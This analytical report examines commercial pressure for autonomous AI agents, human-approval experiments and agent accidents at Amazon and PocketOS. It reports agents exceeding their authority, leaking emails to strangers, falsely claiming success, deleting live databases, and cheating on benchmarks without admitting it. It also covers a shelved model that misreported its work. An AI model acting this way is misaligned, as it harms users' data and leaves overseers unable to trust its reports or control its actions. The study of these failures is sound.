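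The features of the March releases are better evidence of OpenClaw's influence than their dates. Computer use was an obvious next step for a lab that already sold an office agent. Help Net Security's *Anthropic acquires Vercept to expand the capabilities of AI computer use* reports that Anthropic bought a startup to improve it, citing people's use of Claude for increasingly complex work. But The Information also lists taking orders through Telegram and iMessage among Claude's new features, which an office agent doesn't particularly need and which had helped make OpenClaw famous. In eight weeks, a lab could more easily finish a product already in development, add a feature people were talking about and announce it than invent a new product. OpenClaw probably changed which features came first and how companies advertised them, and it may have brought some releases forward by weeks or months.

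Companies marketed several of the rivals on their tighter limits. Perplexity's agent requires approval for sensitive actions, keeps a full record of every session and has a switch that stops it at once, according to The Next Web's *Perplexity turns your Mac mini into a 24/7 AI agent* (2026). NemoClaw restricts the files, network connections and data an agent can reach. For example, a development team can let an agent contact one named AI service and block the rest of the network, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia turns OpenClaw into an enterprise platform with NemoClaw*. Claude asks before it opens a new application, and some applications are off-limits by default. One marketer called Dispatch "OpenClaw for grown-ups" and estimated that it did 90% of what OpenClaw did, far more securely.

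These companies evidently believed that businesses wanted what OpenClaw could do but would refuse to grant the access it required. This fits the surveys, in which many large buyers wanted agents to do more but still wanted a person to approve the result. It also counts against the simplest claim about demand, that buyers only push labs to loosen limits. Yet tighter limits can increase the total amount of work that agents do autonomously. A bank that forbids its staff to install OpenClaw might give 5,000 of them a restricted agent, and they would then hand over work they used to do themselves.

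### Claude Code's default setting

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every change to a file and every command. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, an optional setting that replaces most of these prompts with an automated check. On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans. On October 22 Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would make the same change on those plans the next week, extending the setting beyond coding.

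Before auto mode existed, experienced users were already turning approval off in over 40% of sessions. Anthropic's March announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, mentions users who bypassed every check and warns that the results could be destructive. Another reason it gives for the feature is that users can't start a large task and walk away if the agent keeps stopping to ask for approval. By August, Anthropic described the setting as a balance between users' wish not to be interrupted and the need to prevent harmful actions.

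The public evidence for the order of events is unusually clear here. People rejected the permission prompts, Anthropic offered a replacement, and the replacement became standard. But many developers also wanted finer control over what an agent could reach, so Anthropic could have responded with narrower permissions that needed fewer prompts. It chose the option that let its agent run longest. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's own site, reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default.

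In August Anthropic kept auto mode optional for Enterprise customers and for those using Claude through its API or a cloud host, to give administrators time to review the change. It planned to make auto mode the default for these customers within about a month. In October it was still promising to email Enterprise administrators before the default changed for their organisations.

This suggests that demand came first from the developers who had to answer the prompts, and later from the people who manage software for large firms. The evidence for that order is imperfect. When auto mode was still optional, Team customers got it first and Enterprise customers were due to follow within days, so Anthropic was not simply serving hobbyists before businesses. A large firm may also want a change as much as a small one does but take months to approve it.

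According to Vorwerck, both kinds of demand existed within Nuro, which develops self-driving technology. Its engineers hated approving every action, but its security and legal staff considered skipping permissions too dangerous. Kai Zhou, a Nuro engineer, began building a tool to approve the routine 90% of actions and send sensitive ones to a person, but dropped it when Anthropic released auto mode. Starting to build a missing feature is better evidence of demand than praising it after release. However, Anthropic chose Nuro for a promotional article, and one engineer's side project does not show how many other firms wanted the same thing.

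Even the enthusiasts wanted autonomy for only some tasks. An engineer at Gusto, a software company for small businesses, worked in twenty-minute bursts and didn't need overnight runs. He only wanted to stop clicking to approve actions, and he still checks each one by hand when he works on production systems. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, told auto mode never to approve messages to other people on his behalf.

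### Marketing, rivals, investors and better models

Companies also shape what customers want, so these releases could have causes other than demand. From August, Claude Code users who had never chosen a setting got auto mode automatically, and some who had chosen another setting could expect to be asked once whether to switch. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the extra computation. Most people keep a default, so high use of auto mode after August is weak evidence that customers would have asked for it. Behaviour from before March is better evidence, because users then had to make a deliberate effort to remove the permission prompts.

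Other companies used OpenClaw in their marketing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told companies they all needed an "OpenClaw strategy", and visitors to Nvidia's conference could build their own agent there. In GamesBeat's *Nvidia announces NemoClaw for the OpenClaw community*, the company said that always-on agents need dedicated computing, which Nvidia sells. The technology journalist Heath (2026) heard the head of the chip designer ARM cite OpenClaw as a reason to expect far more AI use per person. Chip companies benefit from always-on agents, whichever lab makes them. The buyer of the web address AI.com, which cost $70 million, advertised a secure version of OpenClaw during the Super Bowl, but the programmer Willison (2026) found that visitors to the site could only reserve a name.

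But marketing had failed to sell earlier agents. Tech Brew's *The race to create the new, safer OpenClaw* reports that Perplexity's browser agent peaked at 2.8 million weekly users and that ChatGPT's had reportedly fallen below 1 million, while ChatGPT had 900 million. Walmart retreated from an experiment with shopping inside ChatGPT after shoppers completed purchases there at about a third of the rate on Walmart's own site. Labs had released these products without waiting for customers to ask, which supports the view that supply comes first, but most customers ignored them, so a lab cannot create demand at will. Google later moved its browser-agent team towards coding agents. Whatever its reasons, the move was consistent with following demand, since people were already delegating heavily in coding.

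Imitation is harder to separate from demand. When Anthropic copies a feature from OpenClaw, it may fear falling behind a rival, or it may have learned from the rival's success that its own customers would like the feature. A product manager would probably give both reasons. Rivalry better explains the speed of copying, because customers who want a feature in March will usually still want it in June, but a competitor may have signed them up by then.

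None of this could have happened until models improved. OpenClaw worked because existing language models could already operate a computer tolerably well, and Steinberger had returned to programming in April 2025 after finding that AI could now handle the repetitive parts. But better models don't fully explain the timing. Steinberger built his prototype in an hour in November, so the large labs could have built such an agent then too, and something other than the models' ability must explain the months they took. Anthropic wrote in August that Claude Code's auto mode made models designed for long tasks, such as Claude Opus 5, more practical to leave running for hours. It had a new model to sell, and customers who had to approve a command every minute would have gotten little benefit from the model's main advantage.

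Investors also put pressure on labs. Perplexity's annual revenue was running at about $148 million in mid-2025, and its internal target for the end of 2026 was $656 million, more than four times as much. The Next Web describes Personal Computer and its business version as the products meant to close that gap. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors are counting on future customers, so their pressure is partly indirect customer demand, but it can lead a company to release an agent before any customer has asked for it.

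### What Amodei concedes about commercial pressure

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". He argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He writes that Anthropic originally hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies would compete on safety.

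Amodei's plan has three steps. Each leading AI company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. That step lets outsiders check what a company does, but it doesn't by itself slow development. The limits on speed depend on other companies joining in, and Amodei presents coordination as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This implies that a lab that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors, and as the head of Anthropic he is well placed to judge that.

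The essay is weaker evidence about buyers. The phrase "commercial incentives" covers customers, investors and rivals. Amodei names two developments that changed his mind: AI's growing ability to build better AI, and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Neither has much to do with what customers requested. His proposal also concerns how capable models become, not how much they do unsupervised. The month after he published the essay, Anthropic announced that it was extending auto mode to most of its apps. The two policies are consistent, but under them autonomy could grow rapidly while progress in capability slows.

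Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the incentives but doubts that he should be the one to manage them. In Karpf's view, Anthropic was winning the race it complained about and preparing to sell shares while boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. Karpf describes the companies as competing for both market share and investors' money. This seems right, and it makes it hard to tell how much of the pressure comes from customers alone.

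### The model OpenAI did not release

Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that keeping a model under control depends partly on its developers stopping it at signs of trouble, whether they choose to or are forced to. OpenAI showed some willingness to do this in the summer and autumn of 2026. On August 7 it said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra, and would expand its safety tests before release (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It had also paused some training for two weeks after the incident that alarmed Amodei. It held back certain larger training runs for longer while it set stricter safety requirements, and restarted a big one on August 28.

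GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, 27 days after OpenAI announced the slowdown. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got it first, and paying subscribers and businesses were to follow within days. OpenAI may have finished its safeguards quickly or felt that it could not wait any longer.

OpenAI then took a more drastic step, confirming on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a report for The Wall Street Journal, writes that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help. Buyers of autonomous agents pay for this ability. But the model did badly on alignment tests, which measure how well a model keeps to what people want from it.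 Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had become less honest about what it had and had not done, and more prone to pushing ahead without asking permission, at times using outside tools and services even where this might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds Jain's remark that OpenAI wants its development to be safe inside the company as well as when it ships a model to users.

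Labs do not release every autonomous model they could sell. Zeff calls this case rare, however, and the decision hurt OpenAI less than it might have, because customers already had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than four weeks old, and the gain in autonomy was only postponed. OpenAI said it would concentrate on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable.

The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra would also have been a problem for its buyers. A shop, for example, would not want a refund agent that reports payments it never made or makes payments nobody authorised. OpenAI could therefore have shelved the model to protect the public, its customers or its own reputation. A model that served its buyers well and put only other people at risk would be a harder test of a lab's resistance to demand.

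### What the order of events can show

Dates can rule out some explanations for a product's release, but they are much less useful for proving one. OpenClaw's surge in late January cannot explain why Anthropic built Cowork, which was already on sale. But suppose that a better model in late 2025 made it practical to leave an agent alone for an hour. Users would have started switching off approval prompts, and labs would have started building products for unattended work. Users might well have moved first, since changing a setting takes a minute and building a product takes months. This would look just like a lab responding to demand, even if the lab had never looked at what its users were doing.

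Labs also plan for customers they expect to have, so demand can shape a product before outsiders can observe it. Journalists favor cases that make a good story and rarely cover popular open-source projects that every lab ignored, so the known cases probably make labs look more responsive than they are. A company's stated reason for a release is weak evidence, because crediting user requests makes the company look better than citing revenue.

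Internal lab documents could settle much of this. The most useful would be Anthropic's product plans from before late January 2026. If Dispatch was scheduled for the summer and a later version of the plans moved it to March, with OpenClaw as the stated reason, then demand or competition sped it up by a few months. If it was scheduled for March all along, Axios was wrong about Dispatch. Records of lost sales would help separate the effect of customer demand from that of competition, because they would show whether firms had turned down Claude over its prompts or its missing features. Minutes of launch meetings would show what happened when safety staff wanted more time and sales staff had a customer waiting. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the useful records would be those showing whether OpenAI estimated the revenue it would lose and how large a loss it was prepared to accept.

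Anthropic probably has one of the best measurements of buyer demand. For months, auto mode was available to Enterprise customers but off by default, and administrators could turn it on for their whole organisation. The share of customers that did so would show how many large buyers wanted it before Anthropic turned it on by default.

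## Experiments on human approval and on agents that exceed their authority

A firm that keeps approval prompts relies on a person to notice when the agent is about to do harm. Between September 2025 and December 2026, researchers and companies published experiments on how often people notice, how often agents go beyond their instructions, and what makes either more likely. Most of the experiments staged the dangerous moment, so their percentages don't show how often these things happen in an ordinary office. The experiments are a better guide to which risks a buyer could have foreseen, and from what date.

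### Whether people stop a dangerous command

For the study it published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on code in a test environment, knowing they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved the command. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

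| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A person and the check together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. People stopped 137 of the 937 commands that the check caught (15%), but 6 of the 116 that it missed (5%). Six is a small number, but the difference suggests that people and the check tend to miss the same commands. If so, adding a person after the check stops fewer additional commands than their separate rates imply.

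Early in a session, testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they stopped about 5%, while the check's rate stayed flat. Boredom may explain the drop, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start.

Anthropic was replacing the prompts, so it had an interest in this result. The testers also had little to lose, while a developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully and is more likely to know that a command makes no sense for the project. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Real developers probably do better than 13.6%, but they would need a rate more than six times as high to match the check.

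The experiment also tested only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, the check blocked something in about 10% of sessions, so it evidently lets most work through. Anthropic doesn't say how many of those blocks were justified.

Anthropic's records of real use are consistent with the experiment but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems. This makes sense only if people review rare, important requests more carefully than frequent,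 routine ones. Users are much more likely to reject whole plans than single commands, which gives some support for this assumption, but the experiment didn't test it.

### How often agents go beyond their instructions

Human approval would matter less if agents did only what users asked. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do. It defines authority as what the user's instruction allows, which can be much narrower than the agent's permissions. In one case, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but it also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. The account allows this, although the user never asked the agent to post anything.

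The researchers, most of them at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, collected 44 real cases of this kind from news reports, online forums, legal documents and research papers. For each, they recorded the instruction, what would count as finishing the job, and which actions would exceed the user's authority. They varied the cases to produce 286 tasks in areas such as office work, travel, finance and healthcare. In every task, the agent could finish the job properly or take the unauthorised action, and it could ask a simulated user questions.

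Each of four AI models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in each of three agent products, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agent took at least one of the listed unauthorised actions in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort level and product. The choice of product made some difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in about 14% of runs in two of the products and in 18.9% of runs in the third.

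| Comparison | Higher rate | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Source of pressure (87 matched pairs of tasks) | 23.5% under ordinary pressure | 17.6% under malicious instructions |
| Effect of the unauthorised action (91 matched pairs) | 20.8% without direct harm | 17.9% with direct harm |
| Reasoning effort | 19.3% at low effort | 19.1% at high effort |
| Contact with the user before finishing | 21.6% without asking | 14.0% after asking |

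Agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressure, such as a vague instruction or a tempting file close to the task, than in response to planted instructions. A buyer who screened out every attacker would therefore still have most of the problem. Agents overstepped at similar rates whether the action was harmful or harmless, and the small difference could be chance, so their restraint seems to depend little on how much damage they could do. More reasoning made no overall difference to how often they overstepped.

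Agents that completed their tasks also sometimes exceeded their authority. Three of the four models completed about 95% of their tasks, and 19.1% of all completed runs included an unauthorised action. A manager who looks only at the finished work would miss most of these actions, just as someone who gets the right fix for a programming error might never visit the forum.

Asking the user first looks like the most promising remedy. After adjusting for model, product, reasoning effort and type of task, the odds of exceeding authority were 40% lower in runs where the agent asked. But the researchers did not randomly assign which agents asked, and agents that ask may be more careful anyway. Their simulated user also always replied and always refused a proposal that went too far, which Anthropic's testers mostly failed to do. The benefit would probably shrink if the user were a tired clerk. Even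 with the simulated user, agents exceeded their authority in 14% of the runs where they had asked something.

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised. That claim is too strong, because they built every task around a known way of overstepping, and most office work does not prompt an agent to overstep like this. Other features of the test would lower the measured rate. It counted only the unauthorised actions on each task's list, and it limited tasks to five minutes, while real agents may work for hours. The rate in ordinary use could be well below the measured 19.2%, or above it for long jobs. The comparisons between conditions are more useful to a buyer than the overall figure.

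An earlier test of coding agents supports the same conclusion. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes work led by Yubin Qu of Griffith University on agents that do more than a harmless request calls for. In its main example, Claude Code receives a clean-up job and deletes every file it can find, including the only copy of the passwords for a production system.

### Agents with email, chat and full control of a machine

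In those tests, the researchers decided beforehand which mistakes to look for. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) instead set up six OpenClaw agents and had twenty AI researchers spend two weeks talking to them and trying to break them. Each agent ran day and night on its own isolated virtual machine, with email, a chat account and a lasting memory. It could run any command and rewrite its own instructions. Some agents used Claude Opus and others used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

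The agents often obeyed people who had no authority over them. One gave an outsider a list of 124 emails after the outsider claimed to be in a hurry. Another refused to reveal a social security number when asked directly, but passed on the whole email that contained it. Agents also started processes that never ended and reported success when the job had failed.

The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused to forge an email's sender, even after the researcher insisted that it was a harmless exercise, and another refused to alter stored emails. The researchers did not estimate how often agents fail, because they were looking for failures and needed only one example to prove that a failure was possible. The software was also at an early stage and often broke down. Still, by February 2026 a buyer could have known that strangers may be able to persuade an agent with an open inbox and broad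 permissions to give away its owner's emails.

One incident helps explain why Shapira and colleagues found responsibility hard to assign. A researcher who was not the agent's owner emailed it a secret and then pressed it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it proposed resetting its whole email setup, and the researcher agreed twice. The agent did so, lost its access to email and announced that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the owner's mailbox on the email provider's servers.

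The researcher asked for the deletion. The owner had given the agent full control of the machine but no simple delete tool. OpenClaw gave the model its owner's identity but no reliable way to check who was speaking, and the model's developer had trained it to be accommodating. Any one of these parties could probably have prevented the reset by acting differently, so each can blame the others. Shapira and colleagues ask whether to blame such harms on the person who makes the request or on whoever built the agent without enough safeguards, but they don't answer the question.

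The incident also shows that removing one tool does not achieve least privilege. The agent had no delete tool but could still run every other command, and it found a more destructive method.

### Giving an AI a goal instead of rules

A buyer also decides how to instruct an agent, and a vague goal can make dishonesty easier for the person who gives it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* with a game in which participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. The true total was 35 points and the highest possible report was 60, so a participant could gain at most 25 cents by lying.

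In the first experiment, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or left the reporting to a machine. About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. About 75% of those who had to write an explicit rule for each roll, such as "if it shows a 2, report a 6", asked for honest reports. When participants chose examples for the machine to learn from, about half chose honest ones. Others set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and only about 15% of them chose full accuracy. A second experiment, in which people could decide whether to delegate, gave very similar results.

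The last figure looks somewhat worse than it is because the dial had seven settings, and Köbis and colleagues counted everything short of full accuracy as cheating. Someone who moved it one notch may have wanted a little extra money without thinking of it as a lie. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary for the public, reports that between a third and a half cheated to the fullest extent. That is still far more than the roughly 5% who cheated at all when reporting for themselves.

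Firms often instruct agents in much the same way. A manager who would never write "reject valid claims" might tell a refund agent to keep payouts low, and the agent could then find reasons to reject valid claims. The experiment shows that the form of an instruction can change what people are willing to ask for, even when their character and what they stand to earn stay the same. It doesn't show how often this happens at work, where an employee rarely keeps the gain and may have to explain the result to a boss.

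Plain-language instructions, which are how most people direct agents today, had a smaller effect. About a quarter of participants asked for some cheating when they wrote to an AI model in their own words, roughly the same as with explicit rules. They did not ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from people in the die game, and asked for only slightly more in a similar game about taxes. But according to the Max Planck Institute, GPT-4 obeyed instructions to cheat fully in the die game 93% of the time, while people obeyed them 42% of the time, even though they were paid to comply. In the tax game, GPT-4 obeyed 61% of the time and people 26%.

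Labs have since replaced GPT-4 and the other models in these experiments, so the rates of obedience may have changed. The dial's effect on people doesn't depend on how good the models are, since the machine behind it was a simple algorithm. The most effective safeguard, which any buyer could copy, was a sentence at the end of the user's instructions that explicitly banned misreporting the rolls. General reminders about honesty were much less effective for most models.

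In a further experiment, people chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents and were more willing to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. A firm that compares agents only by their results could also choose a dishonest one without meaning to, because an agent that cheats may appear to get more done.

### How much the choice of model matters

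Buyers can now compare models on cheating as well as on results. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and averages their results over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports the highest rate, 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and describes a typical case in which an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, without reporting it.

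A gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance, but smaller differences may be. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. A model's maker is also a poor guide to how often it cheats. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, about an eighth of the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. A firm that chose a model carefully last year may therefore need to compare the current models again.

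Gray Swan funds its own public tests, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it some reason not to offend them. Other tests confirm that models differ. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 earlier models on tasks with tempting shortcuts and found cheating rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. Rates from different tests are not comparable, because each test offers different opportunities to cheat.

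The rankings also change from test to test. Gemini 3.8 Flash came last in Gray Swan's cheating test, but in Zhang and colleagues' matched tasks, the Chinese model GLM 5.3 exceeded its authority more often under every condition. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's best had cheated less. A shop whose refund agent reads emails from strangers should care a great deal about prompt injection, while a firm that lets an agent clean up its own servers may care more about cheating.

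Choosing a better model reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, adds that all five leading models cheated on AISI's hacking tasks and that most did not admit it when asked. An agent's own account of its work is therefore poor evidence that it stayed within its limits.

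### Why limits on access are a stronger remedy

Requiring more approvals after a failure would probably still let many dangerous commands through. If each reviewer independently stopped 13.6% of them, the rate for Anthropic's testers, two reviewers would stop about 25% and five only about half. Real reviewers would probably stop fewer, because people tend to overlook the same things and to assume that a colleague has looked properly. More prompts also make sessions longer, and the testers caught less in longer sessions.

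A limit on access, such as the cap on refunds, works even when no one is paying attention. It also works with whichever model the firm has bought, and whether the agent oversteps because of an attacker, a vague instruction or its own shortcut. In the example from Zhang and colleagues, an account that could read the programming forum but not post there would have prevented the code leak.

The same is true of a near miss inside Anthropic. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode's check caught the mismatch. If Claude's account had been unable to hand out administrative roles, the attempt would have failed even without that check, which missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment.

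Access limits fail when they leave another route open. In a second case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public website instead. To prevent this, a firm would have had to block outside websites as well as restrict the drive. Limits also can't prevent the misuse of access that a task requires. An agent that answers customers' emails must be able to read them and reply, so it could send one customer's details to another.

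In such cases a firm still needs someone to review the agent's work, but less often, as when the shop sends its clerk only the larger refunds. None of these experiments tested how well people review a few important requests when they have enough time. Anthropic's testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session, so a firm that relies on its clerk should test the clerk with an occasional false claim.

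## Accidents involving agents with broad access

Coding agents deleted parts of live systems at Amazon in December 2025 and at PocketOS, a small software company, in April 2026. Both companies said permissions had been broader than they realised, so the accidents are a good test of whether limiting access would help outside an experiment. However, nearly everyone who described them had a product or a reputation to protect.

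### The Kiro outage at Amazon

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells by subscription and also uses itself. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let it make changes to a live system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", roughly the machines and settings the system ran on, and customers lost the service for 13 hours. This account comes from four people who spoke to the Financial Times, as summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

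The harm seems to have been small. Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, failed in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. Amazon wrote in a public reply that computing, storage and databases kept working and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption.

According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer who ran them and gave them the same permissions. The engineer did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required. Amazon confirmed part of this, telling the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It blamed the outage on "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and called the involvement of AI a coincidence. It said that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem.

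The two versions of events conflict less than Amazon's tone suggests. If the engineer had lacked permission to delete the environment, Kiro would have lacked it too, so narrower access would almost certainly have prevented the outage even if Amazon's version is correct. But Amazon explains only why Kiro was able to delete the environment, not why it did. A script written to change one setting would not have deleted the whole environment, even with the same permissions. An engineer might have, and Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, though it gave no figures.

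Amazon also pointed out that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, so someone had either changed that setting or approved the deletion. Amazon has not said which. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and that the result was "entirely foreseeable", which suggests nobody was checking. If someone approved the deletion, they made the same mistake as most of Anthropic's paid testers.

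AWS then made peer review mandatory for access to production systems and gave its staff more training. The Decoder finds this hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim that the outage was simply user error. Such measures can be a sensible response to one person's mistake, but the new rule does show that AWS had previously let an engineer with an agent skip a check it normally considered necessary.

The Financial Times also reported a second disruption, involving another Amazon coding tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first said this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and then called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Too little is public to judge whether the agent's access contributed to it.

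Limits on an agent's access would not have prevented a later failure in Amazon's shopping business. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop as its retail website*, reports four serious incidents in one week in March, including six hours in which shoppers could not check out. An internal document prepared for a meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone removed the phrase before the meeting. Amazon said only one incident involved AI, in which an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer made the change with their own permissions, so even a read-only agent could have contributed to the incident.

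AWS has since offered customers more autonomous agents and more control over them. SiliconANGLE's *AWS launches Kiro Crew, an autonomous agentic orchestrator for 24/7 code development* (2026) covers an August release meant to keep agents coding around the clock. In December, a year after the outage, AWS previewed separate identities for agents, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*. A separate identity makes it easier to give an agent fewer permissions than the engineer who runs it, which AWS had reportedly not done with Kiro.

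### Pressure on Amazon's engineers to use Kiro

About three weeks before the outage, Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) described a memo that made Kiro the recommended coding tool at Amazon. Amazon would continue to support outside tools already in use but did not plan to add more. Its leaders wanted 80% of engineers to use Kiro every week and tracked how many did, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon also ran a leaderboard, since closed, that ranked employees by their use of AI tools. One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated on it after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough.

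This does not prove that pressure caused the outage. The memo did not tell anyone to skip approvals, and nobody has reported that the engineers involved were trying to meet a target. But under a target for weekly use, engineers get credit for running the agent and none for spending an hour setting up an account with narrower permissions for it. Managers who set such a target therefore have some influence over how carefully people use the tool, even if they never mention permissions.

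Demand is also harder to judge because Amazon is both the seller and a user of Kiro. In the memo, Amazon asked engineers for feedback to help improve Kiro, so the seller was creating some of its own demand. Many engineers wanted other tools, and *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool* reports that about six months later Amazon gave in to requests for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Amazon said that 83% of its engineers were using Kiro, but the company had set a target for its use, so the figure is poor evidence of what they would have chosen.

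Amazon's double role as Kiro's seller and customer also affected how it assigned blame. An ordinary customer whose agent deleted a live system would have good reason to criticise the product, but Amazon was selling the product, so it had good reason to criticise the user instead, even though the user worked for Amazon. Its explanation may well be correct, though it is also the one that least damages Kiro's sales.

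### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, the company was using Cursor, a popular coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. The fullest account of what happened is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane.

The agent was doing a routine task in a test copy of the software when it found a credential that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that PocketOS rented from the cloud host Railway. The deletion required an API token, a digital key that lets one program send commands to another, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single command, which deleted the volume in nine seconds. The volume held both the live database and its backups.

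PocketOS had created the key to add and remove web addresses for its services, but the key also allowed its holder to delete live data. Crane writes that nobody at PocketOS knew this, and that they would never have stored the key if they had. Nobody deliberately gave the agent the power to delete the database. Railway had issued the key without a clear warning, PocketOS left it where the agent could read it, and Cursor let the agent search unrelated files and send the command. Cursor and PocketOS had both instructed the agent to avoid destructive actions, but it was still able to carry them out.

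Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have made a narrower key. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit keys by operation, environment or resource. In Railway's account of the accident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that this key had the widest of several available scopes, and that PocketOS could have limited it to one project or even one environment, such as the test copy. He concedes that the process for creating keys did not make the right choice obvious.

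Crane therefore seems to have been wrong about environments, but he may have been right about operations, because none of the ordinary keys that Abdelwahab lists allows changes to web addresses while forbidding deletion. PocketOS probably needed to manage the addresses of its live service, and a key limited to the live environment could still have deleted the live database. Choosing the narrowest suitable key might therefore not have been enough, and other precautions would have worked better.

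| Precaution | Who could have taken it | Likely effect on this accident |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the key out of files the agent could read | PocketOS | The agent could not have used it |
| Limit the key to the test environment | PocketOS | The live data would have been safe, but the key could not have managed live web addresses |
| Offer a key that can only change web addresses | Railway | Railway's system would have refused the deletion |
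| Require a confirmation that an agent cannot give | Railway | The deletion would have waited for a person |
| Require approval for each of the agent's commands | PocketOS, using Cursor's settings | The deletion would have stopped only if the person noticed the danger |
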